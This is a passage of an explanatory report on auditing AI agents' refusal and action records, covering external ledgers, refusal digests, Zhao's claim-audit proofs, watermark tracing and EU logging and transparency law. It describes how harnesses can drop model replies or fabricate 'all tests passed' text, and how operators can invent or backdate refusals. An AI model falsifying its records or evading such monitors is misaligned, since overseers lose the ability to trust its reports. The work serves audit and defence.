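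The draft also requires little information about each refusal. A valid DENY needs only its type, an identifier, the time, the issuer and the identifier of the attempt. The violation category, the policy identifier and the reason, which is text for human readers, are optional. The purchasing agent's log could therefore satisfy the rule with 52 denials and no reasons. Kamimura notes that a recorded refusal shows that someone claimed to refuse and when they did so, but not that the refusal was correct. The draft reports no known implementations by outsiders, and nobody has assessed the organisation's own prototype against it.

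Model refusals fit the draft's original version better than the adaptation. When the model declined to buy desk chairs on Monday, it proposed no tool call, so the harness had nothing to register. An operator who wants to count both kinds of refusal needs one ATTEMPT for the user's request and another for each tool call that follows.

### Refusals in a test run

An operator can also publish evidence that a system refuses forbidden changes when someone deliberately proposes them. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) specifies a signed file for this evidence, called a refusal digest. Each test runs on a new, isolated copy of the system that governs the agents. For each test, the digest contains the rule that should cause a refusal, the exact error the system returned, the kinds of forbidden event that would have been logged if the change had gone through, and the complete event log. Anyone with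 the issuer's public key can check the signature and hashes, recount the results and confirm that none of the forbidden events is in the log.

If the system let through a change it should have refused, the digest records an "unexpected pass" and still verifies, as an accurate record of the failed test. To find out whether the system refused every attempt, the reader has to compare the number of refusals with the number of attempts.

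The digest includes a seed to stop an operator from reusing an old recording. The seed determines the identifiers and the order of some steps in each test, so a log recorded under one seed won't match another. Sabey recommends computing each new seed from the previous digest. But the operator produces all the digests and sets their dates, so they could run a year's tests in one afternoon and release one a week. An outside timestamp would show that a digest existed by a certain date, but not that the test was recent. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the seed on the day of the test.

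The operator also runs the tests, and the current version of the digest doesn't identify which build of the system they covered. According to Sabey, a digest also doesn't cover attacks outside the test suite or behaviour between runs. If the purchasing gate refuses 20 forbidden orders in a test on Sunday, that is some evidence that its rules worked that day. But on Monday the gate might run a different version or read the wrong supplier list, and the digest can't show whether the log contains all of Monday's denials.

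An auditor would have to test the ordinary log by sending test orders through the live system and looking for the denials afterwards. If the log loses 5% of denials at random, the probability that all *n* test denials appear is 0.95ⁿ. That is 36% for 20 tests and just under 5% for 59, so 59 tests without a missing denial would be fairly good evidence that random losses are below 5%. The tests wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only certain kinds of order, or an operator who recognises test orders and logs them more carefully.

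### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can reveal false entries written by the logging software itself. They added a chain to the record of aider, a coding harness, and altered the harness so that its record was false from the start. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, claiming that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered exactly what the harness had written. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false record every time.

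This ledger collects data at two points that a harness can't avoid. All traffic with the model passes through a proxy, which logs each request and reply, and a monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

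Detecting 28 out of 28 was the easiest of the tests, since it involved one harness and two known kinds of falsehood. In the others, the researchers made one change to a copy of each record and had the software check one copy at a time:

| Records | Changes reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, records not used to develop the checks | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
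| Three harnesses, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the software look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions written beforehand, the software would have flagged 37 of the 115. The other two rows don't have this problem. A model that knew the rules found a weakness in the checks, and the researchers fixed it in a stricter version.

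Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, one of the better model readers flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, but also 5% of the originals. A majority vote among three people flagged 37% and 10%. The comparison also found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, the harness that drops rejected tool calls.

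The ledger can't detect every alteration. If the harness shows the model the same false text that it writes in its record, the model's traffic contains that text too. The researchers tested this by changing failed software tests into apparent passes. The process log exposed all 11 cases because it contained each test's real exit code. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code for it and can't show whether someone changed the rest of the text.

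An auditor also has to trust whoever runs the ledger, unless another party has a copy. In the second set of tests, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses in the third set, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. All the tests involved coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that run for days.

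The experiments didn't examine denials by a policy gate, but a record of the model's traffic would help in auditing them. For the blocked email in *Auditable Agents*, a proxy between the harness and the model would have recorded both versions of the email and the denial between them, so an auditor could compare the two versions. The proxy's ledger wouldn't contain the gate's inputs or the policy version, and it would include the reason for the denial only as the harness passed it to the model. If the run had ended with the denial, the harness would have sent no further request, and the ledger would show a proposed email with no result.

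## What an audit of the records can prove

An auditor can't use receipts and ledgers until someone has stated what they should show. A firm that says "a person approves every external email" might mean that someone clicks a button for each email, or that each email falls within a permission someone gave that morning. The same log could confirm one meaning and refute the other. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao therefore begins with the claim, which is auditable if its author specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

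- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which states what evidence leads to which verdict.

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Once these are specified, the firm's statement about emails becomes the claim that, in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. This claim is narrower than the original, with two limits that few readers of the original would have guessed. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows one approval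 to cover a whole batch of documents.

A claim that every action met a policy can receive three verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
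- Undecidable: the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

The method comes from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than financial accounts, a practitioner must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting the work. Zhao leaves out other parts of the accountant's method, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). A single unapproved email among ten thousand therefore contradicts the March claim. An operator who will tolerate a few exceptions has to state that tolerance in the claim.

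### The email case

To teach the method, Zhao made up a set of records for the March claim. No agent was run. The case includes the email to a press address and the extra email that only the mail gateway recorded, both described earlier, and it has five states of evidence:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
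| An email on which the agent's log, the server's grant and the gateway's delivery record agree | This email met P-7 |
| The press email, with a confirmation in the chat window but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim |
| An email whose log entry names no grant, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
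| A fourth delivery that the agent's signed log omits | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the same account |

The email sent during the hour whose log was lost doesn't count as a violation, since a grant may have existed. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping fault. Even without the press email, the March claim would be unsupported until someone matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

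The case includes no measurements, and Zhao hasn't tested the method. A test could plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign what remained. It would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" where it applied, and how long each check took.

### Different events, identical records

Zhao also proves limits on what such an audit can conclude. The proofs assume the following:

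- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It may leave actions out of its records, but it never records an action that the agent didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A world is one possible history of the period, together with the records it leaves. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

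The basic lemma is that if two worlds leave the same records, and a claim holds in one but fails in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in each world. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it holds. Liu and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that a stored revocation notice doesn't prove that every gate has acted on it.

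A single email can disprove the claim that a grant covered every email in scope. Suppose the records show an email in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant that covers it. The claim is then false in every world that fits these records. The email was sent, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions, and no grant covered it, because the complete log would contain any grant that existed. The claim would still be false even if thousands of other emails were properly approved.

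Supporting a claim is harder, and three corollaries give conditions under which it is impossible.

**Coverage.** If the agent could always have sent one more unapproved email without changing the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim. In any world where the claim holds, the agent could send such an email and the team could omit it from the log. The records would stay the same but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies. An auditor who has only the agent's own log is always in this position.

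**Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, but for one action the independent records contain no approval, or one that doesn't specify the recipient. Those records could be the same if nobody had approved the action and the agent's log contained a confirmation anyway, so again no sound rule can support the claim.

**Integrity and completeness.** If an email could go unrecorded, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the team's entries can't reveal the omission, because they all remain valid when an email is never entered. The hash chain in *Hearsay* likewise remained valid despite false records.

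These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log can support the March claim only if no email can leave the firm by another route. The assumption that the logs have independent writers also needs checking in each case. In the example, the firm's IT department supplies the gateway's log and its identity team supplies the grant log. Both are independent of the agent's team, but not of the firm's management, which could in principle order all three to change their records.

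### Three claims about constraints and refusals

Zhao works through six common claims about agents, none of them about refusals. The application to constraints and refusals that follows, including the argument about invented refusals, extends the method and doesn't come from the paper.

Suppose the purchasing agent's user issues constraint C, the ban on purchases, for the whole of March. At the end of the month the operator makes three claims:

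| Claim | Records needed | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| "Constraint C was in force at every step in March" | The issue of C and every suspension, override or revocation; the agent's steps during any interruption | A store of instructions outside the team's control; a proxy that logs the model's traffic |
| "Every refusal had the stated reason" | Every denial with its reason, inputs and policy version; the stored policy | The gate; a proxy that logs the denials returned to the model; whoever keeps the policy files |
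| "Every forbidden request was refused" | Every request; the policy, instructions and facts at the time; the decision on each request; every order placed | Requesters or a proxy; the instruction store and approval system; a gate outside the team's control; suppliers |

In the email case, the auditor needed a complete log to contradict the claim because the violation was a missing grant. For the claim about C, the auditor needs a complete history of the instruction to support the claim, because the auditor has to establish that no event stopped C from being in force. To contradict the claim, the auditor needs only one authentic record of such an event, for example the user lifting C on 12 March, and one step by the agent before the ban resumed.

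An auditor may not need a record of the agent's steps to support the claim that C was in force at every step. If C was in force without interruption from 1 to 31 March, it was in force at every step in that period, including any that nobody recorded. The coverage corollary doesn't apply, because no additional step could make the claim false. But if the user lifted C for an hour, the auditor needs complete evidence of what the agent did in that hour.

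A supported verdict on this claim doesn't show that the gate enforced C, since the gate may have used an old copy of the instructions. Showing that the gate applied C at every step requires a record of every step and of the version of the instructions that the gate used at each one.

The decision rule for the claim about reasons has to define a correct reason. If a reason only has to be sound, the auditor can check it by recomputing the denial from its recorded inputs. A receipt that gives `supplier_not_listed` when its inputs show the supplier on the list contradicts the claim, if the gate issued that denial. Recomputation can show that the named condition failed, but the auditor also needs the gate's record or other evidence to show that the gate evaluated that condition.

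To support this claim, the auditor needs a list of all denials, including any missing from the gate's log. The operator should also limit the claim to gate denials. Usually, nobody can establish why a model refused, so including even one model refusal would prevent the auditor from supporting the claim.

### Invented and omitted refusals

The third claim is the hardest to support. The supplier and the bank have records of any order the agent places, but a refused order leaves no record outside the system. The supplier's records can contradict the claim by showing that a forbidden order went through, but they can't confirm a refusal, because the supplier would also have no order if the gate had crashed, the harness had lost the call, or the agent had never tried to buy anything.

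Receipts signed by the service that receives an agent's call have the same limit. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for the call, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log, so that the evidence doesn't come from the agent or its operator. But a call that a gate blocks never reaches the service, so no receipt exists. The design could provide evidence of a refusal only where the service itself refused the call.

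Refusals are also easy to invent, because a fake refusal takes only one signed log entry, while a fake purchase needs a matching record at the supplier. The team may also have a motive to invent them, since they raise the gate's recorded refusal rate. Suppose the gate refused 40 of 50 forbidden requests in March, or 80%. Adding 150 invented refusals would raise the recorded rate to 190 of 200, or 95%.

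According to Kamimura's draft, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and nobody outside could verify whether any refusals had occurred. A refusal log written only by the provider wouldn't have settled the matter, since the provider could have invented the entries.

Accountants distinguish completeness, which means that every event was recorded, from occurrence, which means that every recorded event happened. In Zhao's model, the team's log may omit actions but doesn't contain invented ones. This assumption is reasonable for emails, because an invented email can't make a false claim about the real ones true, and an invented violation would only hurt the team. However, the model does allow the team to record a confirmation that nobody gave, and the authorization corollary depends on this. An invented refusal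 would make the team look better, as an invented confirmation does, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every recorded refusal happened.

If the auditor also dropped this assumption for completed actions, the press email would be undecidable. The gateway shows only a delivery from a shared account, so the auditor needs the agent's own entry to identify the agent as the sender. Without the assumption, the auditor couldn't rely on that entry, even though few teams would invent evidence against themselves.

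Two hypothetical cases involving order 2, the desk-chair purchase that failed A, B and C, show what follows for refusals. In both, the gate refused every other forbidden request.

- World 1: The agent proposes the order. The gate evaluates it, denies it and records the denial.
- World 2: The agent proposes the order, but the gate has crashed and the call times out. Nobody evaluates it. The team then writes the same denial into the log.

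The log contains the same entry in both worlds, and the supplier has no order in either. The claim that every forbidden request was refused holds in World 1 and fails in World 2, so by the lemma it is undecidable. If the auditor could assume that the team never invents refusals, World 2 would be impossible and the log entry would prove the refusal. An outside checkpoint doesn't help much, because it only forces the team to write the false entry before the next checkpoint.

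The same argument works for any forbidden request:

```
If the independent records would be the same whether the gate
refused the request or the request failed for another reason,
no sound rule can support "every forbidden request was refused".
```

The records alone can't prove the claim. If this one request had failed for another reason and the team had written the same denial, the records would be the same as if the claim were true, but the claim would be false.

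Leaving entries out of the log causes a similar problem. Suppose the gate wrongly allows a forbidden order, but the purchase fails because the supplier's website is down. If the team omits the request and the decision from the log, the records look the same as if the agent had never proposed the order. The claim is false, and an auditor can't detect that from the supplier's list of orders.

### Requesters' copies and independent gates

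Two further records could help. One is a copy of the request and the reply, kept by a requester outside the team's control. The other is the log of a gate that another party runs. In each of these four histories, the operator's log shows a denial of order 2 and the supplier has no order:

| What happened | Requester's copy | Independent gate's log |
|---|---|---|
| The gate evaluated the order and denied it | Request and denial | Denial |
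| The gate was down and the call timed out | Request without a reply | No denial |
| The gate was down and the harness replied "denied" by default | Request and denial | No denial |
| Nobody requested the order | Nothing | No denial |

The requester's copy reveals the timeout and the invented request, but it can't distinguish a real evaluation from a default reply. This matters if "refused" in the claim means that a gate applied the policy. If it means only that the requester received a denial and no order went through, the copy and a complete list of the supplier's orders are enough to show whether order 2 was refused.

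Requesters can also lose or invent copies. If the gate signs each reply together with a hash of the request, a requester can't forge a denial, but the requester's own copy is still the only evidence of a request that got no reply. Supporting the claim also requires evidence of every forbidden request in March, so one requester who kept no copies could leave the claim undecidable. In the purchasing example, the model makes the tool calls, so the closest equivalent to a requester's copy is the log of a proxy between the model and the harness.

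Requesters could also help find omissions. Under Kamimura's draft, each recorded attempt includes a hash of the prompt. A requester who kept the exact prompt could compute its hash and search the log for it. If the hash isn't there, either the log is incomplete or the request never arrived.

An auditor who sends test orders through the live system can keep a requester's copy of each one. Sabey envisages a later version of the refusal digest in which an independent party runs the tests and countersigns the results. Either kind of test would establish what happened to the test orders, but would give only statistical evidence about other orders.

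An independent gate provides stronger evidence. Under the model's assumptions, the gate's log is accurate and the team can't change it, so any denial in the log happened. The auditor would still need a separate list of requests to support the claim, because the gate's log doesn't include requests that never reached it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that could serve this purpose. Every call that needs a credential must pass through it for a signature, which it can refuse on grounds of scope, origin or revocation. Either way, it records the agent, the person whose mandate the agent acts under, the action, the target and the outcome. It signs these records with its own key, which the agent doesn't use.

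Each signed call also carries the latest hash of the component's log, which gives the receiving service a checkpoint of that log. A refused call doesn't reach any service, so no outside party holds a hash that covers the refusal until the next signed call or the next periodic registration with a transparency service. A regular signed signal, or heartbeat, reveals interruptions, which makes it harder to present an outage as a refusal.

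The component doesn't observe actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files. It can include the harness's reports of these actions, but it labels them as coming from the harness. An administrator on the same machine can stop the component, but this leaves a detectable gap. If the agent's own team administers the component, its log isn't independent in Zhao's sense, even though the agent can't sign the records.

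Special hardware could provide evidence of which software was running, and Kamimura mentions this as a possible defence against omissions. But this evidence wouldn't prove that the system logged every request.

An operator without such records could instead claim that no forbidden order took effect in March. An auditor can check this claim against complete supplier or bank records without proving any refusal. That may be enough for a customer who only wants to avoid bad purchases. But it doesn't show that the gate works, because the agent may never have attempted a forbidden order. A customer who plans to rely on the gate for riskier actions needs evidence of its refusals.

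### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives. Suppose several agents write parts of a purchasing report, and someone pastes the report into an email without the agents' names. The logs are gone, and an auditor wants to know which agent wrote a false statement about a supplier.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed a method for this called implicit execution tracing. It has to be in place when the agents write:

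1. Each agent has a secret key. As it writes, the software slightly changes the probabilities of possible next tokens in a pattern that depends on the key.
2. An auditor with all the keys measures how well each one fits each stretch of 64 tokens.
3. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor marks a boundary, and then assigns each segment to an agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text got less than a third right. Existing watermarks, which also hide a signal in generated text, did much better when each agent had its own key. In each setting, the best of them scored about 2 to 7 percentage points below the new method.

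Finding the agent responsible for a failure was harder. The researchers took transcripts of failed tasks in which annotators had identified the responsible agent, and removed the agents' names. A small language model identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases when tracing was used to recover authorship, and in 0% to 4.2% without it. The low scores without tracing are unsurprising, since those transcripts no longer named anyone. With the names intact, the model was right in only about 33% to 54% of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in judging which agent caused a failure.

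The method requires honest agents that add the signal and an auditor who holds the keys. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five points. Heavier rewriting weakens the signal further. The tests didn't cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) acknowledges that tracing can't check a policy or repair an altered record. If tracing shows that the supplier-search agent wrote "S-90 is an approved supplier", the auditor knows which agent to investigate, but not whether B was in force or what the supplier list contained. Tracing is even less useful for refusals, because a blocked order leaves no text in the final report unless an agent mentioned it.

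### What stays out of reach

An audit checks actions against a policy, so it can't show that the policy was right. One rule in *NOMOS* blocked the tools that users needed to log in. A gate that enforced this rule would pass an audit of its refusals, because each refusal would follow from the rule. To find such a mistake, somebody has to compare the rule with its purpose, for example by asking the person who wrote the original policy.

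Records also can't show what an approver understood. Zhao's model assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder, and not from someone using a borrowed password. Even if that is true, manager M may have approved the chairs without reading the order. If the log shows M approving forty orders in one minute, M probably read few of them, but a longer interval wouldn't prove that M had understood them. Asking for approval of every action separately might make this worse, because people can start to approve by habit. A single approval for a clearly defined batch may get more attention, and an auditor can still check which actions it covers.

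Some rules need judgment. If the operator tells the agent to buy only what the department needs, two auditors with every receipt could still disagree about whether the department needed new chairs. The operator could make the rule easier to check by requiring a manager to write down why each purchase is necessary. An auditor could then check that the explanation exists, but it might still be a bad explanation.

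No set of records can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. A verdict also doesn't determine who is legally responsible for a violation, or who should bear the consequences when records are missing. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. If an undecidable verdict carries no penalty for the operator, an operator with something to hide is better off losing the log. A contract could avoid this by making the loss of a required record a breach in itself, without treating the loss as proof that the agent broke its policy.

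## Legal duties and checks of real decision records

Failing to keep a record can also be a breach of the law in itself. The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, and other laws require organisations to tell people why they refused or restricted something. These duties are easy to confuse because both produce records of decisions, but an organisation can meet one without meeting the other. A lender could log every refusal without recording a reason, or send every applicant an accurate reason and keep no log. It could also keep a complete log of the reasons it sent, even if those reasons were false.

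### The duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples of high-risk agents, such as those that score credit applications, filter job applications or triage emergency calls. An agent that only orders office chairs probably isn't high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require its operator to keep its receipts.

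The logs have to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list any fields. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would confirm a particular claim. An entry with the time and the word "deny" is an automatically recorded event, and so is an entry with a false reason code. A regulator might find such a log too thin to reveal risks, but the article sets no minimum.

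Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppose a lender's agent refuses an application on 10 January and the applicant complains in September. Unless another law or the system's purpose requires a longer period, the lender may have lawfully deleted the log in July, so nobody can check the reason for the refusal.

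Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-proof either. A regulator who has only the operator's unsigned log has to trust the operator, but an unsigned entry is still useful if it matches a bank's own record. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is developing software to sign agents' logs, goes too far when it argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could alter them unnoticed.

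None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For products covered by Annex I, which already fall under other EU product rules, they apply from 2 August 2028.
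- A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

An operator who puts a credit agent into service in 2027 and does not change its design could therefore avoid the logging duty for as long as the agent runs.

The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Two drafts, the European prEN 18229-1 on logging and human oversight and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970 on logging by AI systems, were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. Once finished, they could supply detail that Article 12 lacks, such as whether a record of a refusal must include the policy version and the reason for refusing.

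The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office new powers over the operators it supervises directly. The Office can order them to provide access to their systems, explain how they work, and retain all the data and documents it considers necessary for an investigation. It can fine an operator for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and charge up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that an operator withholds correct answers. Operators therefore have a duty to be truthful, but only when the Office asks. An order to retain data can't recover records that the operator never made or has already deleted.

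### The duty to give a reason

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems have a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes. A log with no reasons wouldn't be enough to produce that explanation.

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear than the dates for the logging articles. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) confirms that the amendments left the general date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, so that date seems to apply. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is debatable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

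The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. Under its Article 17, a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account must send that person a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on;
- whether it used automated means;
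- the law or contract term that applies, and why the content falls under it;
- how the person can challenge the decision.

The second item requires the statement to give the actual reason for the decision. If a platform removed a post because of its image but the statement cites the caption, the statement is wrong even if the caption also broke a rule.

In US credit law, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low. If a model refuses someone solely because of a short employment history but the letter cites low income, the letter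 breaches the rule, even if the applicant's income was also low. This requirement is close to the test for a sound reason, but the lender needs to give only the principal reasons, so a lawful letter may be incomplete. The letter also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The rule has no exception for complex models. A lender that uses a language model to refuse applications and copies the model's explanation into the letter takes a legal risk, because that explanation is weak evidence of what caused the decision. For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used and its notice for 25 months, about four times the minimum under the AI Act.

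| Rule | What it requires | Must the reason be the real one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | No reason required by name |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping those logs for at least six months | No reason required by name |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Implied, without a test |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons for each restriction | Yes, it must give the facts relied on |
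| Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | Yes, they must describe the factors actually used |

### The EU's database of stated reasons

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. The statements explain content-moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. The database shows how companies fill in a standard decision record when the law requires it. The error rates below don't carry over to AI agents, because these decisions weren't made by agents or by gates that check agents.

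Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that the EU's eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They couldn't see the posts, so they looked for contradictions between fields within the database, and between the database and the transparency reports in which platforms publish totals.

X had the most contradictions. All its statements recorded that it had used no automation and had acted on the day the content appeared, which the researchers found very implausible. In its own report, X said it had used automated means for 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts. The report covered about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, while the database had only 466,400 statements from X for a partly overlapping period of 100 days. Of those statements, 99.8% concerned synthetic media,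 such as AI-generated images. In the report, the most common violations were violent speech for content, and spam and manipulation for accounts.

Other contradictions may come from different readings of the same field. Facebook reported that it had removed 94% of the content in question automatically, but in the database it marked none of its decisions as fully automated and almost all of them as "partially" automated. The researchers suggest that Facebook's owner, Meta, may have chosen "partially" because people check its software's accuracy. They reject that reading because nobody is involved at the moment of removal.

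Snapchat's error is a warning for anyone who designs reason codes. A few hundred of its statements gave a "trusted flagger" as the source of the complaint. Under the Digital Services Act, a trusted flagger is an expert body that a national authority has appointed to report illegal content, and no authority had appointed one yet. Snapchat runs its own programme with the same name, so the entries were probably true in the company's sense of the term but false in the legal one. Checking a signature or a hash wouldn't have revealed the error.

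### Vague reasons and impossible dates

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, repeated parts of this audit on 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found little improvement. Platforms filled in every required field, but on average they gave 41% of their statements the category "scope of platform service", compared with 43% in the earlier period. This category includes age limits, language requirements, prohibited goods and nudity, so a user given only this reason can't tell what to change, even though the reason may well be true. Four of the eight platforms never used the optional fields that would have added detail.

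The database's design is partly responsible. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the early data, concludes that the structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. The first version of the form had no way to mark an account as the target of a decision, so platforms chose "other" and typed in their own labels. YouTube attached the keyword "other" to about 83% of its early statements and explained that it hadn't finished matching its rules to the database's list. Agent receipts could have the same problem. If a format makes the reason optional or offers a catch-all code, many operators will probably leave the reason out or use the catch-all.

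In 12,010 statements for a single day, TikTok reported moderating content before it was published. These were only about 0.1% of its statements for that day, but a researcher who selected the fastest decisions would pick up all of them, and they could distort the result. A simple check that the decision comes after the publication date would have stopped these entries at submission.

### Two counts of the same decisions

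In July 2025 the Commission introduced a common format for transparency reports, which made it possible to compare them with the database automatically. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. The table shows some of the paper's counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should be about equal.

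| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Different labels can't explain all of these gaps. Snapchat's 0.69 million statements are 28.2% of everything it sent to the database, so its total was about 2.4 million. Even if it had filed all the others under the wrong heading, more than 17 million reported actions would still have no statement. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, the database had far more statements (1.76 million) than the report had actions (2,961).

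The gaps don't show which count is right, because the platform produced both and may have counted different things. For example, if a platform suspends an account with 500 posts, one system might record one action and another 501. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms don't explain clearly how they compile their reports, so outsiders can't easily correct for such differences. Close agreement doesn't prove that the records are accurate. Facebook's two counts in the table differ by only about 7%, yet its reports described extensive automation while none of its statements recorded a fully automated decision.

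Many statements also arrived late, although the law requires platforms to submit them without undue delay. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 30.9 days, compared with 17.6 for TikTok. LinkedIn submitted statements every day with almost no delay, so at least a platform of its size could comply. A long delay leaves time to revise or drop a record before outsiders receive it, though the audit has no evidence that any platform did this. Registering an agent's refusals daily would also leave time for such changes.

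### What the statements couldn't settle

All these audits test whether records agree with each other, but they can't test whether the reason given for a particular removal was true, because the database doesn't include the post. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories to clauses in platforms' terms. A reader could use those matches to see which clause a platform was probably applying, but not whether the post broke it.

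The person who wrote the post has both the post and the statement, so they are better placed to compare the two and appeal. A requester who kept a copy can check a gate's reply in much the same way. Researchers could make such comparisons on a larger scale if platforms gave them the content. The Digital Services Act provides for this access at large platforms, but according to Trujillo and colleagues, researchers have met substantial obstacles in using it.

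Several platforms claimed in their risk reports that they had taken special measures for the European Parliament elections in June 2024. Tessa and colleagues looked for signs of these measures in the database and found no meaningful change in the number or speed of actions. The platforms may have done nothing new, taken preventive measures that led to no removals, or left the relevant details out of their statements. The data fit all three explanations, so the claims are undecidable in the terms used for agent records.

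In September 2024, LinkedIn moderated an unusually large number of comments and labelled them with the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections, which every platform could have used. The label allowed the researchers to link the surge to election misinformation with some confidence. They examined seven other large surges on the eight platforms but couldn't link any of them to the elections, mostly because the stated reasons were too general. On 29 September, for example, Facebook's statements cited only a broad section of Meta's terms on permitted content and conduct.

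### Grok's image safeguards

Statements of reasons at least give outsiders something to compare. Kamimura's draft cites the January 2026 dispute over Grok's harmful images, in which outsiders had no refusal records to check the provider's claim that its moderation worked.

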